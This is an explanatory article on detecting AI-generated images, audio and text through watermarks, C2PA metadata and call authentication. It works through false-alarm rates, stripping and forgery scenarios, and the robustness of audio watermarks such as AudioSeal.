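The checker did not flag any of the 200 real photographs. With a sample of this size, though, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 1.83% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), about 18 times the 0.1% that Google used in its own tests. The five apparently real pictures that Full Fact investigated suggest that false alarms do happen. The politicians who posted them denied that AI had made or edited them. Their denials don't settle the matter, since people may not realise that their editing software uses AI. Google's decision to update its detector makes an error by the detector more plausible.

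When a detector finds no mark, it can be hard to tell whether the mark was damaged or the detector is weak. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a small test in which OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT picture but not a screenshot of it, even though the mark in the McConnell hoax had survived screenshots. The tool may have recognised the original by its metadata, which a screenshot discards, but the article does not specify which signal the tool found.

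The reasoning Gemini adds to a result can also mislead people. When a reviewer uploaded a ChatGPT picture for TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*, Gemini found no watermark and judged from visual clues that the picture was AI-generated. The guess was correct, but a hurried reader could think Gemini had detected a watermark. OpenAI's checker avoids this by reporting only whether it found C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark.

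Schenk's method is also useful for anyone who must rely on a chatbot. A journalist can first submit one file known to have the mark and one known not to have it, each in a new chat, and save every question and reply. Google allows about ten picture checks a day in Gemini, so these two controls use about a fifth of the allowance.

### What a positive, negative or unclear result means

How much a result should change a checker's mind depends on how often AI pictures and real ones would produce it. The rule is:

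odds after the check = odds before the check × (chance of this result for an AI picture ÷ chance of this result for a real one)

In the earlier invented example, half of all pictures were machine-made and 40% of those had a readable mark. If the false alarm rate is 0.1%, a positive result multiplies the odds that AI was involved by 400 (0.40 ÷ 0.001), which raises the probability from 50% to 99.8%. A negative result multiplies the odds by about 0.6 (0.60 ÷ 0.999), which lowers the probability to the 37.5% calculated earlier. At a false alarm rate of 1.83%, a positive result would still raise the probability to about 96%.

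The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the pictures checked are machine-made. If only one in 100 were, a positive result would mean an 80% chance of AI involvement at the lower false alarm rate and 18% at the higher one. Fact-checkers mostly examine pictures that are already suspicious, so they can rely on a positive result more than a platform that scans every upload can.

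Unless it is a false alarm or a forgery, a positive result means that a particular company's AI generated or edited at least part of the file. The whole picture may not be fake, since a real photograph edited with AI can carry the same mark. OpenAI cautions that a signal alone does not show to what extent its tools generated or edited the content.

Suppose a photographer uses Google's AI to remove a lamp post from a real photograph of a protest. A positive result for the hidden mark would be correct, but a headline calling the protest AI-generated would be false. To see what the edit changed, a fact-checker needs the original or another picture of the scene, as The Intercept had in Noem's version. Tools that look for accidental traces of AI can also mislead. NewsGuard found that one such tool, Hive, classified a real café video as AI-generated, apparently because somebody had applied a filter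 or slightly blurred the background.

With video, the location of the mark also matters. Gemini checks the sound and the picture separately, and Google says Gemini will specify which segments contain AI-generated elements. A mark found only in the sound could mean somebody added a synthetic voice to real footage.

A negative result shows only that the tool found no mark it could recognise in that copy. Google goes further on its help page, saying that a missing watermark means its AI did not create or edit the file, but it also says there that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations. Journalists can try other companies' detectors, but these have gaps too. OpenAI's cannot check video, so some journalists submit still frames instead, according to the EBU.

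Finding an earlier copy of a disputed picture is often more useful than running another detector. In September 2026 a picture circulated that seemed to show the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the earliest versions contained a watermark from Google's AI. They also had visible case and document numbers, which matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein records.

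An unclear result leaves open whether AI was used, so a fact-checker should rely on the other evidence. It does not mean there is a 50% chance that the picture is fake. Google says unclear results commonly occur because the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or because the edit was too small to leave a detectable one. A real photograph with a light AI edit can therefore produce either a positive or an unclear result, depending partly on how much the tool changed.

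## What a second layer adds, and what happens when two layers disagree

Fact-checkers who found SynthID in a disputed picture still looked for other evidence. A second mark in the same file could supply some of that evidence. How much the second mark adds depends on whether people who strip one mark also strip the other, and on what checkers conclude when they find only one mark or when the two conflict.

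### Stripping two marks

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that deceivers strip the visible mark from 90% of their AI-generated pictures and the hidden mark from 20%. A viewer who looks only for the visible mark misses 90% of these pictures, while software that reads only the hidden mark misses 20%. Software that reads both misses a picture only if it has lost both marks:

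share that escapes = share without the hidden mark × share of those that also lack the visible mark

If the two losses are independent, a picture without the hidden mark is as likely as any other to lack the visible one, and 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%, of pictures escape detection. If everyone who strips the hidden mark also strips the visible one, 0.20 × 1, or 20%, escape, and the visible mark adds nothing to the machine check.

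Reading the visible mark as well could at best cut the share of pictures missed from 20% to 10%, since only 10% of the pictures still have one. In practice the share would probably stay close to 20%, because someone who bothers to remove a watermark from the pixels is unlikely to leave a logo in the corner.

A second layer adds more when it is about as hard to strip as the first and fails for different reasons. If deceivers strip each of two marks from 20% of their pictures and the losses are independent, 4% of the pictures lose both marks and escape detection. That share rises to 20% if the same pictures lose both. Signed metadata and watermarks fail differently in everyday handling, since a screenshot discards the metadata but usually preserves the watermark. They offer less protection against someone who tries to remove every mark, or who regenerates the picture with another model, which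 may remove both marks at once.

### Forging two marks

Now suppose other people try to make real photographs look AI-generated. They manage to forge the visible mark in 50% of attempts and the hidden mark in 5%, again independently. The table shows how well a checker would do under each of four rules.

| What the checker accepts as proof of AI origin | Deceptive AI pictures that escape | Forgery attempts that succeed |
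|---|---|---|
| The visible mark | 90% | 50% |
| The hidden mark | 20% | 5% |
| Either mark | 18% | 52.5% |
| Only both marks together | 92% | 2.5% |

If the checker accepts either mark, a forger succeeds unless both forgeries fail, which means 1 − (0.50 × 0.95), or 52.5%, of attempts succeed. If the checker requires both marks, both forgeries must succeed, which happens in 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%, of attempts. But only 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, of the deceptive pictures still have both marks, so a checker that requires both misses the other 92%.

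Neither way of combining the marks is clearly better than using the hidden mark alone. Accepting either mark catches two more deceptive pictures in every 100, but lets more than ten times as many forgeries succeed. Requiring both marks cuts successful forgeries by half, but makes the check almost useless against stripping. A pharmacist can insist on both a seal and a code because every genuine medicine pack has them, but when the marks disclose AI, the same rule lets a deceiver avoid detection by removing either one.

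A checker can do better by considering which mark is present. Imagine 1,000 deceptive AI pictures and 100 real photographs on which somebody has tried to forge both marks. About 20 of the AI pictures and 47 or 48 of the real photographs would have only the visible mark, so a picture with that pattern would have about a 70% chance of being real. Only the hidden mark would appear on 720 of the AI pictures and two or three of the real photographs, so that pattern would be strong evidence of AI.

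These results depend on how common forgery is. If there were fewer than about one forgery attempt for every 24 deceptive pictures, a logo alone would point to AI after all. The fake Sora logos show that people attempt forgery, but nobody seems to have counted how often.

### Linking the marks through a database

So far each mark has stood alone. Developers can also connect them, so that a watermark helps to recover metadata that a website has thrown away. A technical document from C2PA describes the method, which for an AI-generated picture works roughly like this:

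1. The AI tool generates a picture and embeds a watermark that contains an identifier.
2. It calculates a hash from the marked picture. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data even slightly.
3. It puts the hash in a signed manifest, attaches the manifest to the file and stores a copy in a database under the identifier.
4. A website discards the attached manifest when someone uploads the picture.
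5. A viewer's software reads the identifier from the pixels and fetches the stored copy.
6. The software calculates the hash of the viewer's picture and compares it with the one in the manifest.

The watermark has to go in before the tool calculates the hash, because embedding it changes the pixels. If a company adds the watermark later, it has to sign another manifest.

The software must compare hashes because a watermark that survives honest editing also survives dishonest editing. Someone could swap a face in a signed news photograph and leave the watermark readable. Without the hash, the software would fetch the original's manifest and treat the altered picture as verified. It would make a similar mistake if a forger had copied the watermark from another picture. A matching hash rules out both cases because it shows that the viewer has an exact copy of what the signer signed.

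*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that any re-encoding changes the hash, even if the picture looks the same. The full check therefore works only when a website has removed the metadata without also compressing or converting the picture.

C2PA describes a more tolerant check, in which the manifest also contains a fingerprint of the picture. The software compares this with the fingerprint of the viewer's copy. The two should still match after light compression, but not if the watermark came from a different picture. However, Young and colleagues warn that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

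C2PA and the Microsoft team would treat a screenshot differently. In one of C2PA's examples, a designer uses AI to illustrate a novel with a famous monument destroyed by a flood, and somebody posts a screenshot of the picture as news. A viewer's browser reads the watermark, recovers the manifest and shows that AI generated the image. Under the Microsoft team's standard, this would be a low-confidence result, because the screenshot's hash differs from the original's. C2PA's approach seems good enough for establishing that an AI tool was involved, but establishing that a news photograph is unaltered requires an exact match.

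The database can also expose a substituted manifest. If someone replaces a photojournalist's manifest with their own and leaves the watermark alone, the software can recover the original manifest and compare the two. If they also replace the watermark and register a new manifest for it, the signer's name is the only remaining clue. That helps a viewer who knows who took the picture, but probably not many others.

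Linking makes the layers less independent, since recovery fails if the database is offline or its owner closes it. There may be many databases, so C2PA envisages a service that directs software to the right one. Young and colleagues say that how best to run these databases, including whether to centralise them, is an open research question. The method is easier within one organisation. A publisher can watermark incoming photographs, pass them through old editing software that discards manifests, and restore each photograph's history before publication.

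### Sixty combinations of results

Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence a checker could have in different combinations of metadata, watermark and fingerprint results. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs a file in a secure online system, uses all three methods, and keeps databases that connect them.

The metadata check has three possible results: the file has a manifest with a matching hash, a manifest with a different hash, or no manifest. The watermark check has five. The software may find a watermark that leads to a manifest with a matching hash, to one with a different hash, or to no manifest. It may also find no watermark, or be unable to run the check. The fingerprint check has five similar results. In theory, that makes 75 combinations. The team lists 60 of them as possible but cautions that the list is not exhaustive.

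Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence, and a file can reach that level by two routes:

- **Through the attached manifest.** The file has a valid manifest and its hash matches. This covers 16 combinations, and the other two checks make no difference to them. The result is the same even if the watermark has disappeared.
- **Through the watermark.** The file has no manifest, or has one that does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. This covers the other four combinations.

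A fingerprint match never produces high confidence, and the watermark lets four combinations pass that would otherwise fail. The counts describe kinds of result rather than real files, so they don't mean that a third of pictures online would pass. The team expects most files to produce no usable result until C2PA metadata becomes more common.

"High confidence" here means only that the file is an exact copy of what somebody signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements. Microsoft could vouch for the truth of the statements only if its own online system had generated and signed the file.

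Young and colleagues recommend that the makers of public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give weaker signals to forensic investigators. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also hide useful evidence. The watermark in the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell survived screenshots, whereas a match with a stored hash would not have. A public tool that followed the recommendation would have shown nothing. It seems more helpful to show a cautious notice that the picture contains an AI watermark and that the extent of AI use is unknown. Young and colleagues allow such notices if the tool clearly separates them from the stronger results.

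Hany Farid, who was not involved in the study, thought it would be "significantly harder" to deceive the public if the whole industry adopted the study's plan, though skilled individuals and governments could still get around it. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, which reports his assessment, also notes that Microsoft itself has made no binding commitment to follow the plan.

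### Reversal attacks

Reversal attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real, can work with a genuine mark. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, describes a real photograph of a sports crowd in which 80% of the people are cheering for the home team. An away supporter who claims the crowd is fake could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a person in the corner, and the tool would correctly mark the picture as edited with AI. A checking service that reports only the presence of AI would then support the false claim.

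The invented forgery rates do not cover this attack. Under those rates, a forger had a 5% chance of putting the hidden mark on a real photograph, but here the company's own tool adds a genuine mark, so the attempt should nearly always succeed. Making watermarks harder to forge would not help, and requiring two marks would not help either if the tool adds both.

The phrase Full Fact quoted from Google's detector, "made or edited" with AI, covers both an invented crowd and a real one with a single retouched spectator. Signed metadata can be more precise. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a manifest can even mark the area AI altered. Young and colleagues want checking tools to show that area alongside a small copy of the original, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

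Someone who edits a photograph to discredit it has a strong incentive to strip the details in its manifest and leave the watermark. This is one reason to store a copy of the manifest in a database.

Young and colleagues also describe an attack that leaves the real photograph untouched. The attacker uses an AI model to make a similar picture from the photograph, then casts doubt on the original by citing a correct finding that the new picture is synthetic. The team considers a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy defence.

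To make an AI picture look authentic, an attacker can remove its marks and attach a manifest that falsely records a camera as the source, signed with a certificate stolen from someone's device. A checking tool can reject the manifest if the owner has reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. Until then, even a strict tool may present the picture as a photograph. In 2025, C2PA started a programme that certifies products and sets rules for withdrawing certificates, and newer versions of its standard record how secure the signing device was.

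Ordinary, unsigned metadata is easier to abuse. An attacker can change the date on a real photograph to make a current disaster look like an old one. A tool that ignores unsigned metadata will not repeat the false date, but it cannot show when the photograph was taken.

The team analyzed these attacks as scenarios and did not test them on viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky's work on deepfake warnings offers some indirect support, because a false warning made some people discount a genuine recording.

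### The case against visible marks

The Microsoft team doubts visible marks partly because people can easily remove or forge them. In *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, Microsoft's summary of the study, three members of the team also warn that people who take a visible mark at face value may not consult the better evidence in a checking tool. The fake Sora logos fit this concern, because a viewer who trusted the logo had no obvious reason to look further.

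Most viewers never open a checking tool. When Google introduced image checks in its Gemini app, a viewer had to upload the picture and ask about it. By May 2026, people had used the app's checks 50 million times, according to IT Brief New Zealand, while Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. Even if every check was of a different marked file, people checked at most one in every 2,000 marked items. Many people may see each item, so the share of viewings that lead to a check must be far smaller.

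In the earlier example, suppose, generously, that 1% of viewers check for the hidden mark and that everyone notices a visible one. As before, deceivers strip the hidden mark from 20% of their pictures and the visible mark from 90%, independently.

| What viewers have | Viewings of deceptive pictures without any warning |
|---|---|
| A checking tool for the hidden mark, and no visible mark | 99.2% |
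| The same tool and a visible mark | 89.3% |
| A platform label whenever the hidden mark is present | 20% |

The visible mark added almost nothing when software checked every picture. It helps much more when hardly anyone checks, though it still misses most deceptive pictures. A platform that read the hidden mark automatically and showed viewers a label would do far better than the other two arrangements, assuming viewers noticed the label.

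Young and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which platforms show a notice based on authenticated metadata. If regulators insist on visible marks in the content itself, the team wants one standard design that people everywhere can recognise. It also suggests software could compare a logo in the picture with the signed metadata. This would expose a fake logo only if genuine files usually kept their metadata, but Sora clips usually lost theirs on social media. As long as platforms miss as many AI-generated posts as they did in Indicator's first audit, removing the visible mark leaves most viewers with no warning.

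### Valid metadata that contradicts a watermark

A checker who reads both layers may find that they conflict. Nemecek and colleagues produced AI-generated pictures whose signed metadata recorded only human editing, while a watermark in the pixels identified them as AI-generated. Each layer passed its own check. The team did not have to break any encryption, because a signer can omit information and still produce a valid signature.

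They sorted files into four states, according to whether each file has a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark. The table lists two versions of the state with both marks.

| Signed metadata | AI watermark | The study's name for the state | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Silent zone | Very little |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Fragile provenance | AI was probably involved, to an unknown extent |
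| Valid | Not found | Authenticated content | The metadata is as trustworthy as its signer |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified synthetic | Both layers indicate AI |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | Authenticated fake | At least one layer is wrong or incomplete |

To test whether software could recognise these states, the team generated 500 pictures and made seven versions of each, 3,500 images in all. One version had no marks, one had only a watermark, and one had a watermark and honest metadata. The other four had a watermark and misleading metadata, and three of these had first gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

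Nemecek and colleagues then applied what they call a cross-layer audit. The software validates the manifest, looks for an AI disclosure, runs the watermark detector and compares the results. It classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory marks.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the test contained no difficult cases. The watermark stored 256 bits, and the detector reported a mark if it read at least 75% of them correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was eight standard deviations above chance. Unmarked pictures averaged 50.2%, and no marked picture scored below 90.2%, even after cropping or the simulated screenshot. With such a wide gap, the software only had to apply the comparison rule correctly to get a perfect score.

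In the more revealing test, the team submitted the same AI picture three times to the public website for checking Content Credentials. Without metadata, the site showed no credential. With honest metadata, it labelled the picture as AI-generated. With misleading metadata, it labelled the picture as edited by a human and did not mention AI. It showed only one warning, that the issuer of the team's home-made certificate was not recognised. Nemecek and colleagues expect that a trusted certificate would remove this warning, but they did not try one. They also did not test the systems that social media platforms use.

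Their results cover only still images and one unusually robust watermark. All the pictures were AI-generated, so the researchers could not measure how often the audit would wrongly flag a real photograph. They also did not test files with a valid manifest and no watermark. A deceiver could produce such a file by stripping the watermark from an AI picture and attaching misleading metadata. The audit would accept the file as authentic because no watermark would contradict the metadata. The researchers consider this failure arguably more dangerous than the contradiction they studied.

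They also argue that C2PA's standard lets a signer omit the AI origin. C2PA's paper, published four months later, describes stricter requirements. A standard manifest must record whether the software created the item or opened an existing one, and the manifest of a newly generated AI picture must name an AI source. By that account, the misleading manifests in the experiment were incomplete, and a strict validator should reject them. However, the paper is only guidance, and the formal specification takes precedence over it.

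Stricter rules also cannot make software disclose information it does not have. Suppose a designer downloads an AI-generated picture from a website that has discarded the manifest, adjusts the colours and exports the result with new metadata. That metadata may accurately describe the adjustment but omit that the picture came from AI. It would then conflict with the watermark even though nobody lied.

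Nemecek and colleagues suggest that signing software should look for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. To do this thoroughly, an editing program would need access to many companies' detectors, and some of those detectors are private. A shared watermark such as SynthID would reduce the number of detectors needed.

### Which layer to believe

In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working system that compared the two layers. Some tools now read both, including OpenAI's checker and, according to the EBU, Gemini. But a tool can read both marks without comparing them, and a user who sees that both are present could assume that they agree.

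The Microsoft team's procedure has a related gap. Young and colleagues consider the watermark check unnecessary once the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches. A tool that stopped there would give a high-confidence result to a misleading manifest from a trusted signer without checking the watermark. Their list of 60 combinations also has no entry for a file whose attached manifest matches but whose watermark leads to a manifest with a different hash. An AI picture could produce that result after someone edited and re-signed it. The team recognises the wider problem but leaves open how best to check whether a file's provenance information is what one would expect.

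Calling a conflict between the layers an "authenticated fake" assumes that the watermark is right, but the detector could have raised a false alarm, or somebody could have forged the watermark and signed the result. If a site checked a million genuine, signed photographs with a detector that had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would find about a thousand contradictions. A tool should therefore report the conflict itself, for example that the metadata records only human editing but the picture also contains an AI watermark.

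A database of manifests could often settle the disagreement. If the watermark contains an identifier, the checker can use it to look up the manifest that the AI tool originally signed. A manifest signed by an AI company for a nearly identical picture would be strong evidence that the newer metadata left something out. It could also show whether the tool had only retouched a real photograph. A copied watermark would lead to the manifest for a different picture, and a falsely detected watermark would probably lead to no manifest.

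## Synthetic speech: spoken notices and inaudible watermarks

An audible mark takes up listening time or covers part of the speech, while a logo can share the screen with the picture it marks. Speech services therefore have even more reason than image services to rely on hidden marks, but people listening on the telephone have almost no chance to check them.

### Marks that people can hear

The clearest mark is a spoken notice that AI generated the voice. A tone can also work if listeners know what it means. China's labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, accepts either. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a spoken label must mention AI, describe the audio as generated or synthetic, and be spoken at a normal rate of about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute.

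The alternative is the rhythm "short long short short", Morse code for "AI", although without a pause after the second signal it is the letter L. The standard requires the rhythm to be clear and distinguishable but sets no pitch, volume or length. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* describes such cues as a lighter-touch form of labelling. They interrupt less than a spoken sentence does, but like the Sora logo, they warn only people who have learned what they mean.

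A provider can put the label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, and one position is enough. A label at the beginning comes before the generated speech, so trimming the first few seconds removes the label without losing any speech. Someone may do this without bad intentions, just to share the best ten seconds. The government's labelling measures, in a translation from the law firm Sidley (2025), also let a service display a prominent sign in its interface instead, but a recording of the sound does not include that sign.

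Repeating the notice would protect short excerpts, at a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose a notice lasts n seconds and a new one starts every P seconds. In the worst case, an excerpt begins just after a notice has started, so it must last P + n seconds to include a complete one. To mark every excerpt of L seconds, the provider needs

P ≤ L − n

and the notices fill n/P of the recording. At the standard's slowest normal rate, the six Chinese characters for "generated by artificial intelligence" take three seconds. To protect every ten-second excerpt, this notice would have to start every seven seconds and would fill 43% of the recording. Protecting only 30-second excerpts would take 11%, which is still a lot for an audiobook. An editor could also cut out every notice and join the remaining pieces. Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxWatermark*, give the same two reasons for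 preferring inaudible marks: audible ones can spoil the listening and are easier to remove.

### How AudioSeal marks a recording

The speech company ElevenLabs has agreed to use Google's SynthID. AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta and two French research groups, is easier to examine because its design is public and several outside teams have tested it. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe how it works:

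1. A speech service generates a recording, s, which consists of 16,000 numbers, or samples, for each second of sound.
2. A neural network called the generator listens to s and produces a second, much quieter recording, δ, of the same length.
3. The software adds the two together, so the marked recording is s + δ.
4. A second network, the detector, later gives every sample a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to carry the mark.
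5. The software averages the scores and reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5.

The software finds marked segments by applying the threshold to each sample's score instead of to the average. This matters when someone inserts a few cloned words into a real interview. If one second out of ten carries the mark, the average score is only about 0.1 and the recording as a whole is classified as unmarked, but the individual scores still show where the cloned second is.

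The detector learns to locate the mark by training on clips that are only partly marked. The researchers took marked one-second clips and replaced short windows in each with the original sound, silence or a piece of another recording. They then penalised the detector for every sample it classified wrongly. In their test with one marked second in a ten-second clip, the overlap between the segment the detector found and the true segment scored 0.99, where 1 is an exact match. WavMark, an earlier system that searches in one-second blocks, scored 0.35.

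The mark stays inaudible because of auditory masking, in which people do not notice a quiet sound when a louder one occupies the same pitch range at the same moment. During training, the software splits the speech and the mark into short windows and pitch bands, and measures how loud the mark is relative to the speech in each. It penalizes the generator mostly for the windows where the mark stands out most, so the generator learns to place the mark under the loud parts of the voice.

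AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, for example to identify the version of the model that produced the speech. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 messages, too few to give every recording from a large service its own database entry. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, assigned random messages to 200 recordings, and two received the same one.

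San Roman and colleagues advise companies to keep their detector's internal settings secret. When the researchers attacked the watermark with full knowledge of the detector, they usually defeated it and the speech still sounded good. Attackers without that knowledge had to damage the sound much more. Anyone can download the published version of AudioSeal, so a company that wants this protection has to train its own private version.

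### What the marks survive

*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed outside test. It put five watermarks on 200 five-second clips of speech and applied 28 kinds of distortion, one at a time. No watermark survived all 28. The table shows the share of marked clips each detector found when allowed to flag 1% of unmarked clips by mistake. Each of the last two rows is an average over four methods.

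| Distortion | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of everything above 4 kHz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Opus, a common compression format | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Room echo | 96% | 98% | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| Light background noise | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Neural re-encoding, higher data rates | 75% | 0% | 79% | 32% | 56% |
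| Neural re-encoding, lowest data rates | 1% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 31% |

The test conditions favoured the watermarks. The 1% false alarm rate is ten times what Google allowed in its tests of SynthID, and the researchers adjusted each detector's threshold separately for every distortion, which nobody can do with a clip of unknown history. They had also built one of the systems, MaskMark.

A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, which can't represent any sound above 4 kHz. A watermark survives this only if enough of it lies below that limit. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance company, tested seven audio configurations in October 2026. After they converted marked clips to the telephone rate and back, AudioSeal's standard version still read 99.9% of the message bits correctly, while its streaming version got 50.5%, no better than guessing. The standard version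 puts most of its signal below about 2 kHz. The streaming version seems the natural choice for live speech, but it puts most of its signal between about 4 and 6 kHz, which makes it unsuitable for phone calls.

Results like these depend heavily on the settings. WavMark passed the 4 kHz test in the table but failed a similar one in the AudioSeal paper. A real call can also add dropouts and several rounds of compression, which neither test reproduced.

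Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on another phone adds room echo, background noise and a change of tone all at once. O'Reilly and colleagues tested these effects only separately. AudioSeal's marks survived echo 96% of the time, light noise 100% and a change of tone 99%. If the losses were independent, about 95% of its marks would survive all three. That is probably optimistic, since the team warns that a chain of distortions may be harder to withstand than any single one. The noise alone would almost always destroy WavMark's marks.

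Re-encoding speech with a neural codec can remove its watermark. The codec compresses the speech into a compact code, from which a neural network rebuilds the sound, generating plausible fine detail to replace what the code left out. Watermarks like AudioSeal are hidden in that detail, so the rebuilt voice sounds the same but no longer carries the mark. Regenerating a picture with another AI model can remove its watermark in much the same way. O'Reilly and colleagues write that neural codecs suppress detection to near zero for every watermarking system, though their figures show the Collaborative watermark surviving in 37% to 44% of clips with three of the four lowest-rate codecs. They also warn that platforms may adopt these codecs to save bandwidth and unintentionally strip watermarks.

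Later studies also found that neural compression weakens audio watermarks. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, which compared four systems, found it the hardest test even for systems trained to resist it. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that AudioSeal and WavMark do well under ordinary processing but degrade severely under neural re-encoding. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) introduces a watermark that works on the compact code instead of the finished sound. In its developers' own tests, repeated re-encoding left AudioSeal detectable in 11.2% of clips, WavMark in none, and the new watermark in 89.3%, though the new watermark's message was readable much less often.

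*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) presents a newer kind of mark, which the speech model builds in as it chooses its sounds, and calls it complementary to the older marks added afterwards. The added marks cope well with cutting and shifts in time, while the built-in mark better withstands repeated re-encoding, so a service could use both.

A checker still needs the right detector for each mark. Sedaghati and colleagues tried to build a general detector using a collection of ten watermarking methods. When tested on methods it had not been trained on, it scored a marked clip higher than an unmarked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After ordinary processing, the figure fell to about 54%.

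False alarms are also poorly measured. AudioSeal's detector flagged none of the 46 unmarked clips that Kazempourradi and colleagues tried, but with so few clips the true rate could be as high as 7.7%. The researchers calculate that it would take 3,688 unmarked clips with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

### A call from a cloned voice

Suppose an accountant answers a call in which a clone of her director's voice asks her to approve a payment within minutes. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scenario and cites research in which people recognised cloned voices little better than chance.

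Most of the layers described so far would not help her. A phone call has no file to carry signed metadata or to upload to a checking website. The voice may carry a watermark that survives the phone line, and AudioSeal's detector is fast enough to check live sound, but during the call her phone would have to be running the detector for whichever service the caller used. As with pictures, she could conclude very little from a negative result. A recording of the call might help the police after the money has gone.

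An audible notice would immediately warn the person receiving a cloned-voice call, if the cloning service inserted one and the caller could not remove it. A caller who plays prepared sentences can cut the notice out beforehand. Someone speaking through a live voice changer has less opportunity to edit, but can use software that adds no notice. Audible notices are better suited to automated calls from honest operators. China's standard provides for such calls. In frequent exchanges, such as those with a customer service bot, it treats the beginning and end of each round of conversation as the beginning and end of the audio.

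The phone network can also check a call before she answers. The US communications regulator requires a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company signs the call data and grades its confidence that the caller may use the number. This signed metadata reaches the listener only if her phone turns it into a visible notice. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) lists the system's weaknesses. It depends on a US-centred system of certificates, older parts of the network often lose the signature, and users don't see what the grades mean. By the figures the researchers cite, a quarter of calls with the middle grade are robocalls, as are a third of those with the lowest. They are promoting an alternative, so they have reason to stress these faults, but one limit is built into the design because the signature concerns the number and not the person. It could expose a fraudster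 who fakes the director's number, but not one who calls from a legitimate number and claims to have a new phone.

Both teams would mark the genuine caller instead of the fake one. In CallShield, the two parties agree on a secret in advance. During the call, their phones exchange a challenge and a reply, hidden in the speech at 25 bits a second, and only a phone that has the secret can produce the correct reply. A recording of an earlier call fails because each call uses a new challenge. The exchange takes 63 seconds on average, which is slow for an urgent request, though an accountant could refuse to discuss payments until it finishes.

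In Ultrasound Watermark, the caller's phone emits sound too high to hear, picks up the echoes from the moving mouth and jaw, and uses them to create a watermark in the speech. A cloned voice played from a loudspeaker lacks the matching movements. The method adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay. Hao and colleagues tested it with 22 speakers and eight phone models. Both people on the call need the same app, as they do with CallShield.

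Such a mark certifies that a caller is genuine, much as a hologram on a carton certifies a product, so a missing mark is a reason to suspect fraud. The strength of that reason depends on the quality of the line. In its developers' tests, CallShield authenticated 99.2% of genuine callers on clear audio and over 95% under common distortions, and never accepted a caller without the secret. If 1,000 calls claimed to come from a bank that always uses CallShield, and ten were fraudulent, about eight genuine calls and all ten fraudulent ones would fail the check on clear lines. A call that failed would then have a 56% chance of being fraudulent. On poor lines, up to 50 genuine calls would fail too, and that chance could drop to 17%. Either figure is high enough for the customer to hang up and call the bank's published number.

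## Generated text: written notices and statistical watermarks

Text is the hardest medium to mark both visibly and invisibly. A logo is part of the picture and a spoken notice is part of the recording, so someone has to edit the file to remove them. A notice under a chatbot's answer is separate from the answer, so a user who copies one paragraph can leave the notice behind without meaning to. Pasted text also has no file to carry signed metadata. Software can darken a pixel too slightly for anyone to notice, but to change a word it has to choose a different one, which readers will see.

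Software can insert invisible characters into text, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that these can leave noticeable traces. In 2025, users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI attributed them to a side effect of training. For ordinary prose, that leaves developers with a written notice and a hidden mark made up of the model's word choices.

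### Notices that travel with the text

Some Chinese chatbot companies try to keep the notice attached to the text. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In response, Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot began showing an "AI-generated" notice and adding a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot adds visible and hidden tags to its text and that Tencent advised users not to remove them.

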